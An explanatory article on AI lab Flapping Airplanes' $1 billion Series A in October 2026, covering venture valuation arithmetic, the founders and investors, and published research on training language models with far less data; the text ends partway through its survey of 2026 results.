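# Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion Series A at a $6 billion valuation (October 2026)

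## The funding round and the terms needed to follow it

Flapping Airplanes, an artificial intelligence research lab in San Francisco, announced on 21 October 2026 that it had raised $1 billion in a Series A, which is usually a startup's second large sale of shares. The venture capital firms Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the round. Sequoia Capital, Kleiner Perkins and GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, also took part. Bloomberg reported that the deal valued the lab at $6 billion, four times its valuation in January, when it raised $180 million in its seed round, the first large sale. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company had no product on sale.

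The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded the lab with Aidan Smith in late 2025. It was about two months old and had 11 people when it announced the January round, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). The press calls such companies neolabs, meaning heavily funded AI startups that do research first and build products later.

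Much of the public account of the founders comes from firms that own shares in their company, and it is flattering. In Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, a post from January, one of the firm's investors writes after a two-hour walk that "Ben Spector is a sensation." Ben Spector studied for a PhD at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré, according to GV's *Better Wings*, and co-founded Prod, a student-run incubator that helped several startups early on, including the coding-tool maker Cursor and the chip designer Etched. GV puts the combined value of the companies around Prod at more than $50 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much Prod helped them. Asher Spector, a year older and a former debate champion, had recently finished a PhD in statistics at Stanford. Smith worked for three years at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, while still a student at Georgia Tech,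 and held a Thiel fellowship, a grant for young people who want to build things instead of studying.

The company's name plays on the old argument that AI may not need to imitate the brain, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A flapping aeroplane, by contrast, would borrow something from birds. Sequoia's David Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, called the name "a nod to a more biological notion of machine intelligence". Index Ventures read it more loosely, as a sign that the founders want to question assumptions and look for ideas in unusual places. Both readings fit the lab's founding idea, that people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the text that AI models consume.

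EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) separates the company's statements from Bloomberg's reporting. The company gave the amount raised and named the two lead investors. Bloomberg reported the $6 billion valuation and named the other three firms. TechCrunch reported the January valuation of $1.5 billion, so the fourfold rise is calculated from two press figures. There is no particular reason to distrust either figure. Asher Spector and Smith both spoke to Bloomberg for its October article, so its reporters had access to people who knew the price. Still, an outsider would need the share price and the number of shares to check a valuation, and private companies seldom publish those.

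### What a valuation is

In a venture round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The money goes to the company to pay for staff and computers. Founders sometimes also sell a few of their own shares, and that money goes to them. One investor, the lead, negotiates the price and main terms and usually invests the most. The others mostly accept what the lead has agreed. Index Ventures and Lux Capital co-led this round, so they shared that job.

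A handful of people negotiate the price of a private company. On a stock exchange, thousands of buyers and sellers continually adjust the price by trading, and anyone who thinks a share is overpriced can bet against it. Someone who thinks a private startup is overpriced can only decline to invest, so the price doesn't reflect their opinion.

Suppose a startup has 8 million shares, all owned by its founders and staff, and an investor agrees to pay $5 for each new share. The existing shares are then worth 8 million × $5 = $40 million. This is the pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money arrives. The investor puts in $10 million and receives 2 million new shares, bringing the total to 10 million. The post-money valuation is 10 million × $5 = $50 million, and the investor owns 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%.

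Two short formulas cover every such case:

- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The company in the example has $10 million in new cash. The other $40 million is the value, at $5 each, of shares that nobody sold. It would become cash only if someone bought those shares, and there is no guarantee that anyone would pay $5 for all of them. Similarly, Flapping Airplanes received $1 billion in October, and its $6 billion valuation is what all its shares would be worth at the price the new investors paid.

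A startup's headline valuation tends to be higher than what the whole company would sell for. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company sells cheaply. This makes a preferred share worth somewhat more than an ordinary one, but the usual valuation multiplies the preferred price by all the shares.

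Confusing pre-money with post-money valuation can greatly distort the calculated stake of new investors when the new money is large compared with the company's value. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the Paris startup of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, "not including dollars raised". The $3.5 billion is therefore the pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation is $4.53 billion, and the new investors hold about 23%. A reader who mistook $3.5 billion for the post-money valuation would put their stake at 29%.

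News stories often don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. Axios' *Air-defense startup Singularity secures $80 million* (2026), for example, reports that the startup's Series A "values Singularity at $400 million". If that is post-money, the investors bought 20% of the company, and if it is pre-money, they bought 16.7%. Stanciuc doesn't specify which kind of valuation Flapping Airplanes' $6 billion is either. Singularity's round was also a 2026 Series A with two lead investors, but Flapping Airplanes raised more than twelve times as much.

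When a company sells nothing, investors have no profits on which to base a price, so they estimate its chance of success and what it would then be worth. If an investor thinks the invented startup has a one-in-twenty chance of one day being worth $1 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, investing at a $50 million valuation breaks even on average. In practice the investor would want to pay less, because the money may be tied up for years and later rounds will create more shares and shrink the stake. Cahn, writing about research-led AI in general, describes projects that may take five to ten years and a strategy of making many bets that will each probably fail. An investor can pay a high price for such a lab while believing it will probably come to nothing, if the possible payoff is big enough. Small changes in the estimated odds also change the price a lot. Raising them from one in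 twenty to one in ten doubles the startup's value, even if nothing at the company has changed.

### Data, compute and chips

The investors' chance of a return depends on two technical efforts, one to train models on less data and one to get more work out of each chip.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training text in the same unit. According to *Flapping Airplanes*, startups.gallery's directory entry for the lab, a person takes in "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". That count excludes everything a child sees and hears other than text.

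Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text. Later stages train the model to follow instructions.

Data efficiency is how much a model learns from a given amount of training data. A method is 5 times as data-efficient as the standard one if the standard method needs 5 times the data to match it. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The estimate is rough, with an upper end ten times its lower end.

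Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Most of it happens on GPUs, chips that perform huge numbers of simple operations at once. Most GPUs come from Nvidia, which is also an investor in Flapping Airplanes. a16z's *Investing in Unconventional* puts a typical training run for a leading model at hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The venture firm was explaining why it had backed a startup that wants to make more efficient hardware, so it had some reason to emphasize the number, but nobody disputes that it is very large.

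A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. A model normally runs as a long sequence of kernels, each doing one step, and the chip can sit partly idle between steps. Better kernels waste less of the chip's time. Smith told Bloomberg that Flapping Airplanes has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Part of that work is a megakernel, a single kernel that does the job of the whole sequence. Asher Spector gave 10% more performance from each chip as an example of a worthwhile gain. For a company with 100,000 GPUs, that would be like getting another 10,000 without having to buy or power them.

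### Saving data and saving compute

It is easy to hear "trains on less data" and conclude "costs less to train". Sometimes that follows, and often it doesn't. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

where the answer is a number of arithmetic operations. The important word is "processed". If the training program goes through the same text five times, it processes five times as many tokens, although the developer has no more data than before.

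Take a model with 10 billion parameters and a standard method that needs 1 trillion tokens of text. Training it takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Now suppose a lab finds a method that is 5 times as data-efficient, so that 200 billion tokens are enough. What happens to the compute depends entirely on how the method works:

| Method | Text needed | Passes over the text | Parameters | Training compute |
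|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 trillion tokens | 1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Data-efficient, single pass | 200 billion tokens | 1 | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Data-efficient, repeated passes | 200 billion tokens | 5 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| Data-efficient, repeated passes, larger model | 200 billion tokens | 5 | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |

All three data-efficient methods save the same amount of data. The first cuts compute by four-fifths, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third doubles it. The larger model also needs more compute after training, because the compute needed to produce each token grows with the number of parameters.

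Co-founder Smith suspects that data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run and could even grow larger, TBPN Digest reports. He points to the human brain as a precedent, since it is large but learns from little text. The digest also reports that most of the January funding is going to compute, which suggests that saving data doesn't automatically save computing power.

Better kernels help with a different problem, which is how quickly the chips finish the work. The rule of thumb still applies, because the model has the same number of parameters and processes the same tokens. A developer who had run out of good text could run experiments faster but would otherwise be no better off.

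Whether saving data or saving compute is worth more depends on which is scarcer. Cahn argued for backing the lab because the internet's text had run out and data, "not compute", was holding AI back. In October, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that demand for AI would outpace the supply of both chips and data. If Cahn is right, a method that learns from less text is valuable even when it uses more compute, because no amount of money will buy another internet's worth of text. A company that already has a trained model and a large electricity bill needs to save compute instead, and would pay for faster kernels even if the model learned nothing new.

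## January 2026: the launch, the first $180 million and the case for learning from less data

Index Ventures had known the Spector brothers for years before they had a company. Mark, one of the firm's investors, knew Asher from when they were students at Harvard and met Ben separately, through Prod. When Asher told him that the brothers were considering starting a company, Mark texted a colleague that he could "physically feel" his excitement, according to Index Ventures.

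Prod formed in 2021 to help undergraduates at MIT, Harvard and Stanford start companies. It is so secretive that GovTech's reporter had to rely on outsiders to learn about it for *Ivy League Student Groups Help Members Launch Startups, Court VCs*. One of them had heard that when a student wanted to build parking-lot software, Prod made him find the chief executive of the biggest parking company and get dinner with him. Three alumni companies (Mercor, Etched and Cursor) are together worth an estimated $45 billion, so GV's figure of more than $50 billion for a slightly longer list is plausible.

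Most of that growth seems to have come after Ben Spector stopped running Prod. Its companies raised $25 million under his leadership, according to the Hertz Foundation's short biography, *Benjamin Spector*. Prod is therefore better evidence that he can spot talent than that he can build a company. Even that is hard to judge, since a programme that ambitious students compete to join will have successful alumni whatever it teaches them. Prod did give him connections, and a Boston venture capitalist told GovTech that it was "just a group of really ambitious founders" with good ties to investors, mostly on the West Coast.

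The brothers studied different fields. Ben took two degrees at MIT, and his doctoral research at Stanford combined machine learning with computer systems, including the GPU software that became part of the company's pitch later in 2026. Asher entered Stanford's statistics programme in autumn 2021, according to his Stanford University profile, *Asher Spector*, which lists a 2024 paper on locating real signals in data.

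### The seed round

The lab introduced itself on 28 January in a post on X, promising to "assemble a new guard in AI". It had raised $180 million at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a note congratulating a former student, gives the same two figures. The investors bought 12% of the company if $1.5 billion was the post-money valuation, or 10.7% if it was pre-money. The $1.5 billion valuation came to about $136 million for each of the 11 people who worked there.

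The investors give different accounts of who led the round. GV wrote that it was co-leading with Sequoia, "with participation from Index and Menlo" (Menlo Ventures). Index wrote that it was co-leading with GV and Sequoia. The online encyclopedia IQ.wiki follows Index's version and lists several smaller investors, including XTX Ventures and Conviction.

Both versions could be true if the money came in stages. GV wrote of the "initial funding rounds", in the plural. Sequoia's portfolio page dates its partnership with the lab to 2025, while Menlo Ventures' page dates Menlo's to 2026. Perhaps GV and Sequoia led a first investment in 2025 and Index helped to lead a second one in January. This is a guess, but if it is right, the earliest investors may have bought in at a valuation below $1.5 billion, and their shares would then have more than quadrupled in value by October.

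Cahn called the company the "young person's AGI lab". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Ben and Asher were 25 and 26, and the lab's recruits included medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics and physics, as well as more experienced researchers. According to TBPN Digest, Smith said the lab was staying out of the bidding war for people who had already trained models with a trillion parameters because it valued curiosity and problem-solving more than experience at that scale.

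In its post, GV praises recruits "who have not yet been indoctrinated into the dogma of scale". This makes some sense, since a lab that wants new learning methods has less use for expertise in running the old ones. But it will eventually have to show that its methods work on large models, and then it will need people who know how large models go wrong. Young people were also cheaper to hire, which matters to a company with $180 million competing for staff with companies that have many billions.

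### The founders' argument

The founders reason that because people learn from far less text than models do, much better learning methods must exist, and a lab could find them. Those methods would make AI useful in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics, scientific discovery and trading, and inside companies that have little data of their own.

How large is the gap? The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which makes roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The lab's own description, in the startups.gallery entry, allows people "at most a few billion". The ratio depends heavily on which numbers one picks:

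| Text a person takes in by adulthood | Gap if a model uses 20 trillion tokens | Gap if a model uses 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 100,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 3 billion tokens | about 6,700 times | about 67,000 times |

The company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient matches the row with 200 million tokens. The "few billion" in its own description gives a ratio in the thousands or tens of thousands. The two statements are compatible because "at most" allows a lower number, but the million-fold figure requires a low count for the person and a high count for the model. The founders seem to expect disagreement. According to IQ.wiki, the lab's website lists disagree@flappingairplanes.com for anyone who disputes the estimate.

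A fair comparison also needs two learners that reach the same level, and a person and a language model end up with different knowledge. The model was trained on text about every branch of law and medicine and can write in dozens of programming languages, while a person who has taken in 200 million tokens knows one or two languages and perhaps one profession. Some of the model's extra text went toward that breadth, so the raw ratio overstates how much worse it is at learning.

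Still, it would take a very large correction to make the gap disappear, and Patel goes through the usual candidates.

One is that evolution may have "pretrained" people over hundreds of millions of years, so that the text they read as children is only the last stage. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution could instead have found a good learning procedure, including the right loss functions (the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce). This reply supports the founders' claim that a better procedure exists, but it gives less reason to expect that a lab will find one, since evolution took a very long time and a lab has a few years of funding.

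Another possible explanation for the gap is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel reckons that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap with a model trained on 20 trillion tokens falls to 200 times. He doubts that sensory data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of it. That is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but a blind child still touches, hears and moves around. It therefore doesn't show that a learner could do without physical experience altogether, as a language model that reads only text must.

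The last candidate is size. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, so perhaps models only need to grow. He tests this with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

error = fixed minimum + A ÷ parameters^0.34 + B ÷ tokens^0.28

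Here A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute optimally between size and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its former size without increasing the total error. That permits about 8.5 times less data (1.82 raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.28), which Patel rounds to 10. Even infinite size closes very little of a gap of thousands or more, and he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

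The calculation extends the formula far beyond the models it came from, and it assumes ordinary training, so it doesn't show what a different training method would achieve. Still, it strengthens the founders' main inference that if people really are thousands of times more data-efficient, simply building bigger versions of today's models is unlikely to match them.

Not everyone accepts that size matters so little. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that the brain's resemblance to a 100-trillion-parameter model was a coherent explanation of its efficiency. But the participant objected to another proposed explanation, that the brain replays its memories much as a developer can run a model through the same text four times. People mostly take in nothing new while replaying a memory, so replay replaces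 fresh experience instead of adding to it. The participant agreed that repetition helps anyone with plenty of compute and little data, but thought it did little to explain the difference between people and machines. Experiments on language models had made considerable progress by late 2026, but they bear on the practical question more than on the biological one.

### Estimates and targets

People often treat the lab's estimate of humans' advantage in data efficiency as a target for its models. They cite goals of 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold improvement, but neither goal traces back to a founder's published words. The 100,000 figure is probably the lower end of the estimate, and the origin of the 1,000 figure is unclear.

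In TBPN Digest's paraphrase of the launch-day interview, Smith reasons that if the lab made models a million times more data-efficient, customizing AI for a particular industry would become a million times easier. That statement is conditional, and the summary's author may have made it stronger. Index wrote only that models "could be orders of magnitude more data-efficient". The Decoder reported that Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, set his startup Core Automation the goal of using 100 times less data. Meeting that goal would be a huge advance, but it would still leave most of Flapping Airplanes' estimated gap open.

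Smith also moves quickly from one kind of learning to another. The big ratios are for learning language from scratch. A company that wants to customize a model starts with one that already reads and writes well, and needs it to learn the company's own procedures from perhaps a few hundred documents. A method could be excellent at learning language from scratch but only a little better than existing methods at learning those procedures.

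Patel argues that models are poor at both. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of earlier experience count as training, Patel says, self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. These comparisons are rough, but they are more relevant to the lab's future customers than the token counts, because they concern learners that already know a lot.

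In the same interview, Asher Spector said that companies with little data of their own are stuck between AI vendors who ask for more of it and internal teams who are disappointed with the results. He has also blamed the slow spread of AI in general on models being "much less data-efficient than humans", according to IQ.wiki. But security rules, old software and worries about who is liable for mistakes also slow adoption, and a model that learns from less data would not fix those problems.

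### No customers yet

The founders decided not to work with customers at first, even though they could name some who might pay. Smith argued that revenue shifts a company's effort from research to delivery. The lab planned to publish some of its research soon, but in early February its projects and methods were still secret.

The founders revealed little about their plans, but they were considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure nearly all developers use to adjust a model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its error. "We want to try really radically different things," they told TechCrunch in February. Researchers have tried to replace gradient descent for decades, and it has outlasted the alternatives because it works so well on very large models. Somebody may well find a better method, but judging by past attempts, any particular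 one is unlikely to succeed.

Smith acknowledged that he knew little about the eventual product, including whether the models would be small, cheap or able to run on a customer's own machines. He suspected that data-efficient models might be larger and no cheaper to run.

This uncertainty affects who would buy. A drug company with results from 300 experiments might pay ten times the usual price for a model that could learn from them, since it can't easily get more results. A company that answers millions of routine customer questions has plenty of examples and mainly wants each answer to be cheap. If Smith's suspicion is correct, the lab's natural customers are businesses like the drug company, a valuable market but a much narrower one than the market for AI as a whole.

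### Research against scaling

Cahn's case for investing contrasts two schools of thought. People who believe in scaling want to spend as much as the economy can bear on larger versions of current models, while people who believe in research think AGI is two or three breakthroughs away. Cahn admits that the two overlap, since breakthroughs make compute more productive and researchers need GPUs. But he thinks a company that puts compute first will prefer projects that produce results in one or two years, while one that puts research first should also take on the slow, risky projects he favours.

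He also worries that large AI companies are hiring away the people who would otherwise do PhDs. He argues that if these people all work on scaling, AGI could arrive later, because nobody will be left to pursue the unpopular ideas that breakthroughs often start from. Flapping Airplanes would offer them something like a PhD, with independence and long time horizons, but with a salary closer to industry levels.

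GV makes a similar argument in stronger language, accusing the industry of a "scale orthodoxy" and a "stagnation of philosophy". All these posts are advocacy by investors who had just bought shares. They are also recruitment advertisements, and Cahn's ends with the lab's hiring address. GV also wrote that firms with stakes in the established labs backing Flapping Airplanes "tells you everything you need to know" about the opportunities left in AI. But those firms could equally well be hedging, since an investor with a large holding in a company that relies on scaling has good reason to put a much smaller sum into one that might make scaling obsolete.

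Two of the investors wrote that they would have backed these founders whatever the idea. Cahn opens by describing the rare founder an investor would back "no matter what they are working on", and Index begins in nearly the same way. This is a common and often sensible way to invest in a two-month-old company, but it means that the January price is better evidence of how investors rated the Spectors and Smith than of whether anyone had checked the science.

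Cahn's most important factual claim is that data is now the bottleneck, but developers can turn compute into data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times, an automatic checker picks the attempts that succeeded, and the model trains on those. Patel describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation. It works only when the model already has some chance of solving the problem, so developers also pay experts to write worked examples, and the firms that supply these experts earn billions of dollars a year. The supply of good data is therefore limited by money and compute as well as by the size of the internet.

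Asher Spector complains that developers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach one task at a time, and that what a model learns on one task carries over poorly to the next. Patel similarly compares the result to Frankenstein's monster, with "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples sewn together". But he also explains that the established labs can accept this because they pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Nobody would bother to teach a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but the expense is easy to justify for a model that will do the work of a great many programmers at once.

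So the investors' case depends on how much valuable work developers can't prepare for. Patel thinks there is a lot, even in software engineering. He also says the large labs hope to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. If this works, companies with far more compute could solve the problem before a bet that takes five to ten years pays off. Cahn thinks such long bets are neglected, and in January they probably were, compared with the sums going into scaling. But Tworek was already trying to raise $500 million to $1 billion to work on much the same problem.

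## How much less data language models can learn from: research up to late 2026

Flapping Airplanes does not appear to have published any results on data efficiency, so other researchers' public results are the best available test of its thesis. The best methods of 2026 match ordinary training with about a tenth of the text, though only on small models and with a lot of extra compute. The founders hope for far larger gains. They also need data to be scarce, and the large labs' recent progress makes that less certain than it looked in January.

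### A child's words and a model's

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another. The organisers explained in their original call for papers that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, and that they rounded up to set the larger limit.

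English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so a 12-year-old's 100 million words is about 130 million tokens. That fits well with Patel's estimate of 200 million tokens by adulthood, and suggests that the founders were right to use a low count for humans in their comparison. The count for models is harder to determine because most large labs keep it secret. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for a pair of open models, gives only "trillions of tokens". Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 270,000 times the 12-year-old's total and well inside Flapping Airplanes' range of 100,000 to 1,000,000.

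Some of this gap comes from a business decision. The Chinchilla study found that a developer who wants the best model for a fixed amount of training compute should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Leading models use up to 100 times more than that, according to Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Their developers choose this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If text had been expensive, they would have trained bigger models on less of it, and the gap would look smaller even with the same learning methods.

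Physical experience and an evolved brain may also explain part of the gap, even after Patel's replies. BabyLM has tried adding vision, in a track where models learn from images as well as text. In the 2024 round, no entry in that track beat the organisers' baselines. Just adding images evidently isn't enough, and perhaps nobody has yet worked out how to make them useful to a small language model.

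If the gap comes from having a body, or from half a billion years of evolution, the lab may be unable to close it with any change to how a model learns from text. Researchers can still test training methods without settling the cause, by holding the amount of text fixed, changing the method and measuring how much the model improves.

BabyLM is a narrow experiment of this kind. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes BabyLM's two main tracks as contests on syntax benchmarks, so an entry could do very well and still know far less about the world than a 12-year-old. In the 2024 round, entries that used more compute tended to score higher, a pattern that recurs throughout this research.

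### The forecast that text would run out

People worried about the supply of text well before Flapping Airplanes existed. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known forecast in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated how much public text people had written and projected when developers' growing demand would reach that amount. In the first version, they warned that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. By 2024, they instead expected developers to be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text.

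The change came partly from evidence that well-filtered web pages could stand in for books and encyclopaedias, and that developers could train on the same text several times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Patel puts leading models' training datasets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest may already be close to the limit, though the tenfold range in Epoch's estimate makes it hard to be more precise.

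The growth rates are less uncertain. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples each year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times more compute. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes the same comparison and calls compute "effectively unbounded". It also notes that text is already scarce in some areas, including languages other than English, good code, mathematics and medicine, so a medical AI company would be short of data today even if a general shortage were years away.

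Villalobos and colleagues suggested three ways around the limit: generating synthetic data, carrying over what models learn in fields with plenty of data, and getting models to learn more from the data already available. Flapping Airplanes is betting on the third, so success with the other two would make its work less valuable.

### What repeated text is worth

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed body of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how well this works in about 400 training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion tokens processed. They found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

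effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))]

Here U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R is the number of repeats after the first pass (so four passes means R = 3), and e is the constant 2.718. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and is about 15.4 when fitted to the experiments. The first repeat is worth about 97% as much as fresh text of the same length, and the 39th about 8%.

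Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens. Four passes give

100 billion × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3 ÷ 15.4))] ≈ 373 billion effective tokens

The training program processed 400 billion tokens, so repetition wasted only 7% of them. With 40 passes, R is 39 and the result is

100 billion × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−39 ÷ 15.4))] ≈ 1.52 trillion effective tokens

With 40 passes, the program processed 4 trillion tokens and wasted 62% of them, leaving about 1.52 trillion tokens of effective text. Going from 4 passes to 40 takes ten times the compute and yields about four times the effective text. Even with unlimited passes, the effective text could never exceed 1.64 trillion tokens.

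According to the formula, a developer with unlimited compute can stretch text about sixteenfold by repeating it, and the first four passes are almost as useful as new text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in programming code could stretch a supply of ordinary language by another factor of two. These results are part of the reason the shortage didn't arrive when people first expected it.

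The formula probably overstates the benefit of many passes. It assumes that another pass always helps at least a little, but real models eventually start to memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else (overfitting). Kim and colleagues found this with a 300-million-parameter model. They note that the 2023 paper acknowledges the problem and excludes most of the overfitted runs from its fit. The right number of passes probably also depends on the size of the dataset. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, in which larger datasets can be repeated more times.

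### Training on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model one could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The researchers judged their results mainly by loss, the standard measure of error in pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 0.7 for 50%. The model's overall loss is the average word loss over a large body of text it has not seen.

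The Stanford group first tried what most developers would: more passes over the data and more parameters. Both eventually made the loss rise. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they could get this way was 3.75, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 2.4%.

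They then turned up the weight decay. At every training step, this setting shrinks all the model's parameters slightly towards zero, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. Memorising a single passage becomes harder, and patterns that appear all over the text survive. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1 and leave it there. The best values in these experiments were between 0.8 and 3.2, up to about 30 times the usual setting, combined with 8 to 16 passes over the text. (So the best number of passes was nowhere near 40.) With this change, larger models became reliably better again:

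loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of that, so there is little to gain from size alone.

The group next improved results with ensembles, training several smaller models instead of one large one and averaging their predictions. Each model trained on the same text, but in a different order and from a different random starting point. Three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model. One explanation is that a text contains many overlapping clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best ensembles used slightly overfitted models, trained with twice as many passes over the text and half the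 weight decay that worked best for a single model. The estimated loss for an infinite number of infinitely large models is 3.17.

To turn losses into data savings, Kim and colleagues worked out how much text the ordinary recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. The compute figures in this table come from the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens processed:

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Data saving | Basis | Approximate training compute |
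|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | trained | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same with unlimited size | 2.29 times | extrapolated | unlimited |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | trained | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | extrapolated | unlimited |

The 5.17-fold figure that people usually quote is for a system nobody can build. The best system the group actually trained was 3.75 times as data-efficient as an ordinary recipe. These are still strong results, because the group had tuned the ordinary recipe carefully and every technique involved is decades old. The best ensemble also beat the best ordinary model by about 9% on three question-answering benchmarks, which the group did not look at until it had chosen its methods.

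An ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to run as one of its members, which is a drawback in a product. The group avoided much of this extra compute with distillation, which means training a small "student" model to imitate a better one. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth as much compute to run. More surprisingly, a student that learned from just one model of its own size outperformed its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit for single models. At least at this small scale, data-efficient models can stay small because almost all the extra compute can go into training, whereas Smith suspected they might have to be larger.

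The experiment most relevant to the lab's future customers tested further training of an existing model, which a company might do with its own documents. The group trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, scored an average of 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. A model given ordinary further training on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The group reported this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

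That number is less impressive than it looks, because the 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier paper, and the group improved on those settings before it added any ensembles. Updating the model more often, after smaller batches of text, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Nobody tried the same change on the full 73 billion, where it might also have helped. Even if the true saving is only fivefold, it came from the sort of task a business would pay for, and it suggests that companies may be wasting much of their specialised text.

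### The best results of 2026

The NanoGPT Slowrun is an open competition to train the language model with the lowest loss on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute or time. The name plays on "speedruns", in which entrants race to train a model as quickly as possible and can use all the text they want. According to qlabs.sh's announcement, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026), the project needed a tenth as much data within a few weeks, when an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, and 18 billion in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from 1 billion.

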